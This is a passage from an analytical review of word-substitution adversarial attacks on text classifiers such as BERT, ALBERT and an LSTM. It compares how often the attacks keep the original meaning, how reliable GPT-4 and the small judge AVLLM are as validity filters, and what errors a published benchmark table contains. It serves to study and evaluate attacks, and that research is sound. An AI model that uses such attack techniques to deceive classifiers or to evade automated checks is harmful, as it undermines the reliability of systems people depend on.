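| All five | 13,797 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| IMDB | 198 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
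| AG News | 1,806 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Yelp | 849 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| MR | 5,691 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | 5,253 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The overall figures are low partly because 79% of the examples come from MR and SST-2, the two datasets with the shortest texts. Only 198 come from IMDB, but that is enough to estimate its BERTScore correlation at between about 0.6 and 0.75, well above the others.

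The likely reason is the number of swaps, which may range from a couple to as many as 50 in an IMDB review. Heavily edited reviews tend to have both lower similarity and lower validity scores, so a similarity score can work as a rough count of the edits. Zhou and colleagues found that validity fell as the number of swaps rose on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, less clearly on MR, and not at all on SST-2. In a ten-word text, validity depends mainly on which word changed and what replaced it, and similarity scores measure that poorly.

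Hauser and colleagues, however, found a strong relation between similarity and validity for single swaps. They sorted the 400 swaps that workers had rated in an excerpt into similarity bands 0.05 wide and calculated the share in each band with an average rating of at least 5. This share rose strongly with the cosine similarity of the two words, and also with the USE score.

The two results are compatible. Hauser and colleagues took equal numbers of swaps from four attacks, including BAE and BERT-Attack, which often insert words unrelated to the original. A similarity score can separate those from near-synonyms fairly easily. Grouping swaps into bands also hides the variation within each band. If 10% of the swaps in a low band and 50% in a high one were valid, the trend would look strong, but a filter that kept only the high band would still let through as many invalid swaps as valid ones.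 Zhou and colleagues' correlations compare individual examples, so they reflect this variation. They also cover only whole-text scores, whereas part of Hauser and colleagues' evidence concerns word vectors.

A similarity threshold is a crude tool, even when people help to set it. Morris and colleagues surveyed workers and set their thresholds where the workers agreed on average that the meaning survived, at 0.90 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentences. Hauser and colleagues object that such thresholds also reject lower-scoring word swaps that their own workers accepted.

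### Which bad substitutes get through

Chiang and Lee found that about a fifth of PWWS's swaps were synonyms in the right sense. PWWS was the favourable case, because it starts from a list of synonyms. They sorted the swaps of other attacks in the same way. The figures below are all for attacks on BERT with AG News. "TextFooler, stricter" is Morris and colleagues' version, with the thresholds just described and a grammar checker.

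| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the same word | Antonym | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |
| TextFooler, stricter | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 0% | 42.9% |

The PWWS row comes from the paper's appendix, which counts the swaps slightly differently from the main text. The share of synonyms in the right sense varied little with the victim model. Across four models, including an LSTM, it was between 15.7% and 16.8% for PWWS and below 1% for TextFooler. TextFooler's share was also low on film reviews, at 0.9% on SST-2 and 1.4% on IMDB.

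The problem starts with the words suggested as replacements. Of the 30 replacements that counter-fitted vectors produced for a word, an average of 27.2 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of it. With BERT, the average was 28.9 when the word was hidden and 28.0 when it was visible. For "team", in a headline about a private space race, the suggestions included "appliance" and "computers" from the vectors, and "helicopter" and "charity" from BERT with the word hidden. TextFooler's final version of the headline included "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

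WordNet has gaps, so not every word in the last column is a bad substitute. Chiang and Lee consider most of these words unrelated, but they did not have people rate them. Hauser and colleagues' workers rated 24% of TextFooler's swaps above "somewhat agree", far more than the 4% that WordNet lists as synonyms in any sense. For PWWS, they rated 13% of swaps that highly, which is close to the share that WordNet lists as synonyms in the right sense. The workers saw Yelp reviews as well as news, so the samples differ, but the WordNet test seems to undercount acceptable swaps when an attack takes its words from a source other than WordNet.

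Chiang and Lee then measured how well word-vector similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad substitute. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, so such a filter catches gross errors. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. The last score is worse than guessing because another form of a word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", is usually closer to it than a real synonym such as "commend" is.

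Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of grammatical form over synonyms. In the stricter TextFooler, other forms of the same word rose from 5% of the swaps to 43%. Most of these keep the meaning but break the grammar, and the attack's grammar checker, LanguageTool, should have rejected them. To find out why it hadn't, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per sentence on average. It reported no errors in a sentence saying that Michael Phelps "winning" a gold medal "and sets" a world record.

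### GPT-4 and AVLLM

Zhou and colleagues used language models because these can detect when a single word has been replaced by its opposite. Their prompt gives GPT-4 the original and altered texts, with the changed words in double brackets. GPT-4 first writes an analysis of up to 50 words and then gives a score from 1 to 5. In the prompt's one worked example, a director's "little" enthusiasm becomes "much" enthusiasm, and the score is 1.

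A score of 5 is for identical meaning and 1 for completely different meaning, but the instructions don't define 2, 3 or 4. In Morris and colleagues' survey, a threshold of 4 meant that readers agreed the meaning was intact, but a threshold of 3 on Zhou and colleagues' scale has no such definition. The instructions also call for a rating of how "similar" the texts are in meaning, which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues warned against. The brackets and the worked example should make up for this, since both direct attention to the change.

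Zhou and colleagues sampled 15,300 texts from the five datasets, taking fewer from the datasets of long texts. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, and had GPT-4 score the 13,797 successful attacks. They used about 12,000 of these to train a smaller judge model and the remaining 1,700 or so to validate it.

The smaller judge, AVLLM (short for Adversarial Validity evaluation with Large Language Models), is a version of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. It was trained to reproduce GPT-4's scores and explanations. Without this training, TinyLlama could not reliably follow the instructions. AVLLM needs little enough computation to run inside an attack, and it produced most of the validity scores in the paper. Both judges generate text with considerable randomness, so a borderline text might pass on one run and fail on the next.

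Zhou and colleagues compared the judges with each other and with human raters.

| Judges compared | Same score | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and humans | 72% | 99% | 0.28 |
| AVLLM and humans | 86% | 99% | 0.15 |
| AVLLM and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% | 0.39 |

One point is a large tolerance on a five-point scale, so the 99% is weaker evidence of the scores' credibility than they suggest. Two judges who picked scores at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time. A judge who gave every text a 2 would be within a point of every 1, 2 and 3. That judge would probably look very reliable here, because AVLLM's average was between 1.2 and 2.7 for every combination of attack, dataset and victim model.

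A filter also keeps or rejects each example by comparing its score with a threshold, so a one-point difference can change the decision. For TextFooler against BERT on MR, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 lowers the filtered success rate from 50.3% to 16.0%. The exact matches are therefore more informative, although a mismatch doesn't change the decision when both scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

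Agreement between raters can look much higher when scores one point apart count as a match, as a study of a different task shows. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 model responses from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Their scores were within a point of each other 95% of the time but identical only 56% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.43, usually called moderate.

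A yes-or-no question may suit a filter better than a five-point scale. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of conversations that five people had also labelled. Where all five people agreed, the judge's agreement with them was 0.63 on a rating scale and 0.93 on a yes-or-no question. Some of the improvement arises because two options are easier to match than several. When the judge was also asked for an explanation, the figures fell to 0.56 and 0.92. Zhou and colleagues expect the explanation to make the score more accurate, and this result gives some reason to test that.

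### How far to trust the scores

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the human raters were five of the paper's authors, who followed the same instructions as GPT-4. They knew the subject well, but they also knew what the team hoped to show. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many examples the humans rated. They report no significant difference between the human and GPT-4 scores on a Mann–Whitney test. That test compares the overall distributions of the two sets of scores, which can match even if the humans and GPT-4 gave high scores to different texts.

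AVLLM agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, which is also odd because AVLLM learned from GPT-4's scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how they trained it. A small model may well smooth out some of the random variation in GPT-4's scores, but a small or unusual sample could produce the same result.

Filtering by people and by GPT-4 produced similar success rates in a pilot study of five attacks. The two rates differed by 0.1 percentage points for PWWS, 1.6 for BAE, 2.2 for TextFooler, 5.5 for A2T and 6.5 for the faster genetic attack. Errors on single texts can cancel out in a rate, so these results are better evidence that GPT-4 is useful for comparing attacks than that it judges any one example correctly.

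Crowd workers seem much more lenient than AVLLM. Morris and colleagues' workers gave TextFooler's attacks on BERT an average of 3.37 on MR, 3.41 on IMDB and 3.05 on Yelp. AVLLM's averages for the same attack, victim model and datasets were 1.95, 2.00 and 1.97. Both scales run from 1 to 5, but their midpoints have different meanings, and the attacked texts differed. Still, a gap of more than a point on every dataset is hard to reconcile with agreement within a point 99% of the time, unless the authors were stricter than ordinary readers or the two questions measure different things.

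Zhou and colleagues trained AVLLM on examples from three attacks on BERT, then applied it to examples from A2T, BAE and the faster genetic attack, and to examples aimed at an LSTM and ALBERT. The change of victim model is probably harmless, because AVLLM's input is only the two texts. A new attack is riskier, because it may make kinds of substitutions that were rare in the training data. BAE takes its words from BERT, as BERT-Attack does, and A2T and the genetic attack use the same word vectors as TextFooler, so the new examples have something in common with the training data. But the paper reports only a single figure for AVLLM's agreement with people, so its accuracy on the new attacks is unknown.

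Some of the examples that Zhou and colleagues publish to show how AVLLM improves an attack cast doubt on that improvement. BAE, PWWS and TextFooler produced these texts with AVLLM as a constraint. In one, a Yelp reviewer's verdict that a show "really wasn't worth seeing" becomes "almost wasn't needed seeing", which is barely English. In another, the "lower depths" of a film become its "small depths". In a third, the "greatest movie ever" becomes the "noblest", which is still praise.

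Some of the sample scores may also be too high or too low. The "smart and funny" review quoted earlier would pass a threshold of 3, even though the explanation for its score mentions the distorted comparison. A change from "true star" to "unfeiged star" received a 5, but the explanation discusses "unfeigned", a word that does not appear in the altered text. A change from "sharp, smart satire" to "sharp, impertinent irony" received a 2. That score is defensible for meaning, but many readers would still take the line as a compliment.

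*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) ran a closer test of this kind on more recent models. Crowd workers had rewritten reviews to change the opinion of the food or the service, and two language models judged whether each edit had worked without damaging the rest of the review. Five people had labelled every version. The models rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the intended opinion, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct according to the human labels. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, partly because of poor fluency or other changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover.

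The study then tested the judges on deliberately planted errors. Reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled text got past both judges in at most 10% of cases, and most of the reversals that passed affected only one part of a mixed review. Small changes of fact passed in 52% to 88% of cases, largely because the rules allowed minor changes in meaning. The judges were thus good at catching the reversals that similarity scores miss, but they also rejected many acceptable texts.

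Errors of this size can push a filtered rate up or down. Suppose that a share v of an attack's successes is really valid, and that the judge accepts a share s of the valid examples and a share f of the invalid ones. The share that passes is

m = s·v + f·(1 − v).

If a judge accepts 50% of valid examples (s = 0.5) and 16% of invalid ones (f = 0.16), as in the test on rewritten reviews, an attack with 40% valid examples would appear to have 30%, and one with 10% would appear to have 19%. The two attacks would therefore look more alike than they are.

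AVLLM's error rates are unknown, but they must follow a different pattern. At a threshold of 3, it accepted only about 1% of BAE's successes against BERT on AG News, which would be impossible if it accepted 16% of the invalid ones. On those texts, at least, its errors must mostly be rejections of valid examples. The formula also limits the effect of such rejections, because v cannot exceed m/s. If AVLLM rejected half of the valid examples, the true share would be at most twice the measured one.

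## Success rates after filtering by meaning: five attacks on LSTM, BERT and ALBERT

The filtered attack success rate counts an altered text as a success only if it changes the victim model's prediction and also passes a judge. Zhou and colleagues calculate it after the attack has finished. If S is the set of altered texts that changed a prediction and t is the threshold, then

filtered rate at t = (number of texts in S that score t or more) / (number of texts the model classified correctly before the attack).

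The published success rates for TextFooler's attack on BERT with IMDB reviews fit a sample of 73 reviews that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler changed the prediction for all 73, so its original success rate is 100%. Of the altered reviews, 42 scored at least 2 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, which gives a filtered rate of 57.5% at that threshold. At a threshold of 3, 14 reviews remain, which gives a filtered rate of 19.2%.

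The denominator stays the same, so a rejected review counts as a failed attack. Dropping the rejected reviews from the denominator too would leave 14 successes out of 14 and return the rate to 100%.

The filtered rate equals the original rate multiplied by the share of successes that pass the judge. An attack can therefore have a high filtered rate either because most of its successes pass or because its original rate is high enough to make up for a small passing share.

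### The pilot study with human judges

Before building their own judge, Zhou and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people and GPT-4 each filtered the output of five attacks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the human results.

| Attack | Original rate | Filtered by people | Filtered by GPT-4 | Points lost (people) | Share of successes removed (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
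| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 87.9 | 88.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 81.0 | 82.0% |
| Faster genetic | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 65.5 | 69.5% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 58.6 | 66.9% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% | 34.9 | 43.6% |

Human filtering exactly reverses the order of the attacks by success rate. BAE had the highest rate before filtering and the lowest after it, while A2T went from last to first. Jin and colleagues listed preserving meaning as one of TextFooler's three advantages, but fewer than one in five of its successful examples passed the filter.

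The paper's abstract states that existing attacks can generate "up to 87.9% invalid adversarial examples". That figure is the gap between BAE's two rates in percentage points. The share of BAE's successful examples that the judges rejected is 87.9/99.6, or 88.3%. The difference is tiny for BAE because its original rate was almost 100%, but it matters for A2T, which lost 34.9 points and 43.6% of its successes. (By coincidence, the paper also prints 88.3 as BAE's loss in points under GPT-4. That is a slip, since 99.6 minus 13.3 is 86.3.)

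Similarity scores did not predict these results. BAE's examples had the highest average USE similarity of the five attacks, and TextFooler's had the highest BERTScore.

Zhou and colleagues do not state which dataset or victim model they used for the pilot, or what score a text needed to count as valid. The human rates mostly fall between the full benchmark's rates for BERT at thresholds of 2 and 3, so the judges' cutoff was probably in that region.

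### The full benchmark

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran the same five attacks against an LSTM, BERT and ALBERT on five datasets. AVLLM, the small judge model they trained on GPT-4's scores, then rated every successful example. Each cell below gives the original success rate, then the filtered rates at thresholds of 2 and 3, all in percent.

| Dataset | Attack | LSTM | BERT | ALBERT |
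|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | A2T | 59.1 / 31.5 / 12.2 | 56.2 / 24.6 / 7.5 | 49.1 / 47.3 / 20.3 |
| AG News | BAE | 99.7 / 19.6 / 2.7 | 96.8 / 15.5 / 1.3 | 94.6 / 18.0 / 2.6 |
| AG News | PWWS | 80.1 / 24.0 / 7.1 | 66.0 / 21.7 / 7.2 | 72.2 / 39.6 / 12.3 |
| AG News | Faster genetic | 95.3 / 36.5 / 13.4 | 90.4 / 37.2 / 11.2 | 90.8 / 38.3 / 13.5 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 98.5 / 31.2 / 6.5 | 93.3 / 23.3 / 5.9 | 92.7 / 26.4 / 7.0 |
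| IMDB | A2T | 92.9 / 62.5 / 41.1 | 75.3 / 49.3 / 19.2 | 71.8 / 53.4 / 19.0 |
| IMDB | BAE | 100.0 / 21.4 / 10.7 | 100.0 / 16.4 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 35.1 / 5.3 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 96.4 / 53.6 / 23.2 | 94.5 / 45.2 / 20.6 | 78.4 / 48.5 / 26.3 |
| IMDB | Faster genetic | 96.4 / 53.6 / 32.1 | 97.3 / 58.9 / 26.0 | 86.0 / 64.3 / 31.6 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 100.0 / 60.7 / 21.4 | 100.0 / 57.5 / 19.2 | 95.3 / 57.9 / 24.0 |
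| MR | A2T | 93.3 / 71.8 / 33.7 | 71.8 / 54.0 / 19.6 | 71.8 / 50.3 / 17.8 |
| MR | BAE | 99.4 / 41.7 / 12.9 | 96.3 / 27.0 / 4.9 | 98.8 / 37.4 / 5.9 |
| MR | PWWS | 90.2 / 58.3 / 29.5 | 79.8 / 44.8 / 18.4 | 78.4 / 51.5 / 25.7 |
| MR | Faster genetic | 93.9 / 71.8 / 36.2 | 87.1 / 57.1 / 20.9 | 86.0 / 62.6 / 31.0 |
| MR | TextFooler | 98.8 / 66.9 / 33.1 | 93.9 / 50.3 / 16.0 | 95.3 / 57.3 / 21.6 |
| SST-2 | A2T | 94.9 / 69.5 / 26.6 | 71.5 / 46.2 / 19.9 | 72.4 / 49.0 / 15.1 |
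| SST-2 | BAE | 100.0 / 36.2 / 4.5 | 98.4 / 26.3 / 2.2 | 99.5 / 22.4 / 2.6 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 89.8 / 55.9 / 23.2 | 81.7 / 43.0 / 16.7 | 81.8 / 46.4 / 22.9 |
| SST-2 | Faster genetic | 93.2 / 72.9 / 36.7 | 80.7 / 53.2 / 19.4 | 80.7 / 53.2 / 21.0 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 100.0 / 66.7 / 28.3 | 99.5 / 51.6 / 17.2 | 97.9 / 57.3 / 20.8 |
| Yelp | A2T | 89.6 / 65.3 / 32.4 | 72.3 / 39.3 / 15.2 | 53.7 / 34.6 / 15.4 |
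| Yelp | BAE | 98.8 / 16.4 / 2.9 | 99.5 / 14.7 / 0.5 | 97.9 / 13.3 / 2.1 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 91.9 / 46.2 / 13.9 | 89.5 / 37.7 / 13.6 | 88.3 / 28.7 / 10.6 |
| Yelp | Faster genetic | 93.1 / 62.4 / 28.3 | 95.8 / 55.0 / 18.3 | 95.8 / 58.1 / 20.4 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 97.7 / 60.1 / 17.3 | 97.9 / 49.2 / 16.8 | 97.9 / 54.8 / 19.2 |

Of the 75 original rates, 47 are above 90%. At a threshold of 3, the highest rate in the table is 41.1%, for A2T against the LSTM on IMDB.

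The paper gives no overall averages. The averages below are calculated from its figures, with equal weight for each of a victim model's 25 combinations of attack and dataset.

| Victim model | Original rate | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93.7% | 50.3% | 21.2% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| ALBERT | 85.0% | 44.2% | 16.6% |

The LSTM is the easiest target before and after filtering, but filtering widens the gap in relative terms. The average success rate against it is only 7% higher than against BERT before filtering, but 56% higher at a threshold of 3. Successful examples against the LSTM also passed the filter more often (22.6%, compared with 15.5% for BERT).

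A plausible reason is that the LSTM changes its prediction sooner. The attacks stop at the first changed prediction, so they alter less of the text when the model is easier to fool. Zhou and colleagues' analysis of TextFooler on MR is consistent with this explanation. Of the examples that scored 3 or more, 95% took at most 152 queries, and 95% had at most 31% of their words changed.

### How much one point on the scale matters

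At a threshold of 2, the filter removes only texts with the lowest possible score, which indicates a completely different meaning. It still removes about half of the successful examples. The averages imply that AVLLM gave the lowest score to 46% of those against the LSTM, 48% against ALBERT and 54% against BERT.

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 then removes about two thirds of the remaining successes against BERT. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB falls from 100% without filtering to 57.5% at a threshold of 2 and 19.2% at 3, so whether the attack usually succeeds depends on the threshold. Moving from 2 to 3 changes the averages more than switching the victim model does.

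Zhou and colleagues propose setting the threshold empirically, from the distribution of the scores. This gives a convenient cut-off, but it does not establish that meaning is kept at a score of 3 and lost at a score of 2. The benchmark's highest threshold is 3, and a threshold of 4, as in Morris and colleagues' survey, could only lower the success rates further.

### The changed ranking of attacks

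The table compares the attacks on BERT, using averages over the five datasets. The last column gives the share of each attack's successes that scored at least 3.

| Attack on BERT | Original rate | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Share of successes kept at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 98.2% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| TextFooler | 96.9% | 46.4% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Faster genetic | 90.3% | 52.3% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
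| PWWS | 82.3% | 38.5% | 15.3% | 18.6% |
| A2T | 69.4% | 42.7% | 16.3% | 23.5% |

BAE falls from first place to last. It also has the lowest filtered rate in all 15 combinations of dataset and victim model, at both thresholds. The percentages imply that BAE changed BERT's prediction on about 965 of 987 texts, and that only about 19 of the altered texts scored 3 or more.

When Garg and Ramakrishnan designed BAE, they noted that BERT might replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". They added a sentence-similarity check to prevent such swaps, but similarity scores barely change when a single word is replaced with its opposite.

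The faster genetic attack has the highest average success rate at a threshold of 3 against all three victim models, though it leads A2T by only 0.1 points against the LSTM. Against BERT, A2T keeps a larger share of its successes after filtering, but it starts with fewer. In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues attacked 100 texts from each dataset and compared the attacks' validity scores in pairs. The results were similar, with the faster genetic attack and A2T doing best and BAE coming last.

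The order of the attacks in between is less certain. Against BERT, TextFooler ranks second at a threshold of 2 and fourth at a threshold of 3. But at a threshold of 3, A2T, PWWS and TextFooler are within 1.3 points of one another, so random variation in AVLLM's scores could easily change their order.

Zhou and colleagues attribute A2T's high scores to its four constraints and recommend that attack designers use more constraints. Their results only partly support this. PWWS has no similarity constraint, yet it keeps a larger share of its successes against BERT than TextFooler, which checks word similarity, sentence similarity and part of speech. BAE checks sentence similarity and does far worse than PWWS. The source of the replacement words seems to matter at least as much as the number of constraints, and Zhou and colleagues also recommend taking replacements from WordNet or counter-fitted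 vectors rather than a masked language model.

### Why AG News loses the largest share

The filter removes a larger share of successful attacks on AG News than on any other dataset, for every model. Against BERT, the filter at a threshold of 3 removes 91.8% of them, compared with 81% to 86% on the other four datasets. Against the LSTM, it removes 90.3%, compared with 69% to 80% elsewhere. In percentage points, however, the average success rate against BERT falls further on Yelp (78.1) than on AG News (73.9), because attacks on AG News succeed less often before filtering.

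The number of swaps probably explains much of this. Chiang and Lee found that TextFooler changes about 9 words in AG News items, which average 38.6 words. Hauser and colleagues report that 24% of the words changed on AG News, compared with 16% on Yelp. TextFooler's examples differed from the original by one or two words in 11% of cases on AG News and 26% on Yelp.

News items presumably need more word swaps than reviews because many of their words indicate the same topic. A football report may contain team names, a score, a competition and several sporting verbs, so if one is replaced, the others still indicate the topic. The opinion in a review may depend on a single adjective.

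The kind of replacement also matters. Hauser and colleagues measured what share of the removed and inserted words were relatively more frequent in the text's true class than in any other class of the training data. On AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler removed met this criterion, compared with 25% of the words it inserted. For PWWS, the share fell from 60% to 16%. AG News has four classes, so roughly 25% of random words would meet the criterion. The share for PWWS was below that, so the attack tended to insert words typical of another topic. A 40-word news item is unlikely to report the same event after nine such replacements.

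A text's topic label often stays the same when its meaning changes, so the filtered success rate for AG News is a particularly poor measure of how often the classifier was right.

### Errors in the published table

The five original attack success rates against ALBERT are the same for IMDB and MR (71.8, 98.8, 78.4, 86.0 and 95.3), as are the BERTScores. That cannot be a coincidence, because IMDB contains full reviews and MR contains single sentences.

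ALBERT's filtered rates for MR and IMDB differ slightly, but both are consistent with samples of 163 texts for A2T and 171 for the other attacks. The IMDB rates for the LSTM and BERT are consistent with much smaller samples, of 56 and 73 reviews. The most likely explanation is that AVLLM scored the MR results a second time and they were then entered in the IMDB rows by mistake. However, the USE similarities also differ, which they should not if the texts were the same. Without the IMDB rows, filtering at a threshold of 3 still lowers ALBERT's average success rate from 84.8% to 15.4%, so the apparent error hardly affects the overall result.

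If AVLLM did score the same texts twice, the differences between the two sets of filtered rates indicate how much its random variation affects the results. The rates differ by up to 3.1 percentage points at a threshold of 2 and up to 2.4 points at a threshold of 3.

ALBERT's results for A2T on AG News also contradict each other, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. The original rate is 49.1% and the rate at a threshold of 2 is 47.3%, so 96% of the successes scored at least 2. By the same calculation, 41% scored at least 3. The average score must then be at least 1 + 0.96 + 0.41 = 2.37, but the table lists 1.99. The loss of 1.8 points is also much smaller than every other loss on AG News at that threshold, where the smallest is 27.6 points for the LSTM and 31.6 for BERT.

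The 1,000 test samples mentioned in the table's caption were probably the total across all five datasets, not the number for each. BERT's success rates fit sample sizes of 374 texts for AG News, 73 for IMDB, 163 for MR, 186 for SST-2 and 191 for Yelp, which add up to 987. A few entries are off by 0.1, which rounding could explain. Weighting each dataset by its apparent size gives BERT an average success rate of 85.5% before filtering and 11.8% at a threshold of 3, close to the unweighted 87.4% and 13.6%.

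Comparisons within one dataset are less reliable because the samples are small. On IMDB, a single review changes the success rate by 1.4 percentage points for BERT and 1.8 for the LSTM. TextFooler's 19.2% success rate on BERT represents 14 of 73 reviews, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 30%. The faster genetic attack's rate of 26.0% represents only five more reviews.

### Why BAE's original rate is so high

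BAE's large fall in the benchmark also depends on its original success rate. Hauser and colleagues ran three of the same attacks against BERT, with the same software library, on AG News and on Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. The table compares the original rates.

| Attack on BERT | AG News, Hauser | AG News, Zhou | Yelp, Hauser | Yelp, Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 66.0% | 92.2% | 89.5% |
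| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 96.8% | 31.5% | 99.5% |

The two groups agree closely on PWWS, which has no similarity threshold for users to set differently. Chiang and Lee used a third set of results, in which PWWS succeeded on 57.3% of AG News texts. Differences between the BERT models or the text samples therefore cannot explain a gap of more than 80 points in BAE's rate.

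The sentence-similarity threshold is the most likely cause. Hauser and colleagues used TextAttack's default of 0.936. Zhou and colleagues list sentence similarity as BAE's constraint but give no threshold. BERT-Attack, a similar attack with a threshold of only 0.2, succeeded on 93.5% of Yelp reviews in Hauser and colleagues' tests, so this type of attack can reach very high success rates when the similarity check is loose.

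Using the original paper's threshold of 0.8 would not be enough to explain BAE's 99.5% success rate in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's own tests on Yelp, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 95% to 31%, a success rate of 67.4%. Even the version that inserts words next to the replaced ones reached only 87.4%. No version tested there reached 99.5%, which suggests that the check in the benchmark was very weak or not working at all. Zhou and colleagues' paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

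The number 0.8 is ambiguous. According to comments in TextAttack's code, BAE built on TextFooler's code, which measured similarity as 1 minus the angle between two sentence vectors and omitted a division by π. In that code, a threshold of 0.8 allows an angle of at most 0.2 radians, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.98. TextAttack corrects for the missing division, which gives an angular similarity threshold of 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936. It applies TextFooler's converted threshold to angular similarity, but it applies BAE's 0.936 to the cosine, apparently by mistake.

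"BAE with a threshold of 0.8" can therefore mean a cosine of at least 0.8, 0.936 or 0.98, depending on how the threshold is read. According to the comments, BAE originally compared each new version with the text just before the swap, whereas the library compares it with the original text. Researchers also override the default. For example, *run textattack*, a GitHub script for running these attacks, sets BAE's threshold to 0.8 unless the user changes it.

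An attack that succeeds on 14.3% of texts cannot lose more than 14.3 points to a filter. BAE's fall from 96.8% to 1.3% on AG News therefore reflects a loose configuration, and other users of BAE may never see a success rate that high before filtering. But Hauser and colleagues found that few of BAE's successful examples keep the original text's meaning under the stricter configuration either.

### An estimate from single swaps

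To estimate the share of valid attacks, Hauser and colleagues started from the workers' ratings of single swaps in short excerpts, described in the previous section. They did not ask anyone to judge a whole altered text.

Under their rule that every swap must pass, the result depends on how many words each attack changed. Let q be the share of swaps that the workers rated above "somewhat agree" and p(i) the share of successful attacks that changed exactly i words. The estimated share of valid attacks is then

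Σ p(i) · qⁱ, summed over i = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24. An attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. With two swaps, the chance is 0.24², or 5.8%, with three it is 1.4%, and with four it is 0.3%. Suppose that 10% of the successful attacks changed one word, 10% changed two and the other 80% changed four. The estimate would be

0.10 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.058 + 0.80 × 0.003 = 0.032, or 3.2%.

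This distribution is invented, but it is fairly close to the real one, since TextFooler needed only one or two swaps for 11% of its examples on AG News and 26% on Yelp. Almost the whole estimate comes from these lightly edited texts, even though most texts are heavily edited.

Using the actual numbers of swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of successful attacks were valid for TextFooler, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. The result depends on the threshold for validity, as Zhou and colleagues' rates do. Raising the threshold from "somewhat agree" to "agree" lowers q for TextFooler from 0.24 to 0.12, and lowers the result in the invented example from 3.2% to 1.4%.

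The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that each swap affects later ones, but they argue that the simplification makes the estimate too high. One reason is that readers probably become stricter as the changes accumulate. Another is that every attack except PWWS tries to keep the last swap as mild as possible, so the earlier swaps must be worse than average.

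The estimate could instead be too low. Acceptable swaps may cluster, because some texts are full of words with good synonyms and others have hardly any. In the extreme case, if all the swaps were acceptable in 24% of the texts and none were in the rest, 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. When an attack changes only one word, that swap is also its last, so by the observation about last swaps it should be milder than average. A q of 0.24 is therefore probably too low for one-word attacks, which contribute most to the sum.

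### Why the two estimates differ

Comparing the two studies requires converting Zhou and colleagues' rates into shares of successful attacks, the quantity Hauser and colleagues estimated. The AVLLM columns are for attacks on BERT.

| Attack | Hauser, estimate | Zhou, people | Zhou, AVLLM at 3, AG News | Zhou, AVLLM at 3, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | About 4% | 18.0% | 6.3% | 17.2% |
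| PWWS | Just under 4% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| BAE | About 1% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The human judges in Zhou and colleagues' pilot accepted several times as many examples as Hauser and colleagues' estimate allows. The main reason is probably that the pilot's judges rated whole texts, while the estimate counts an attack as valid only if every word swap passes. Someone reading a complete review can overlook one odd word if the overall message survives, but that word is enough to fail the attack under the stricter rule.

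The workers may also have been stricter because they saw only short excerpts, whereas the pilot's judges saw the full text with the changed words marked.

The choice of texts also contributes. Half of Hauser and colleagues' results come from AG News, where attacks change the most words. On that dataset, AVLLM's figures at a threshold of 3 are fairly close to the estimate for TextFooler and BAE, but not for PWWS. The datasets and the threshold may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but the pilot leaves out details needed to tell how much.

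## How many examples survive when only the class label must stay the same

Checking only whether a text keeps its label removes fewer adversarial examples than checking whether it keeps its meaning, and removes very few for some attacks.

### A survey of nine attacks

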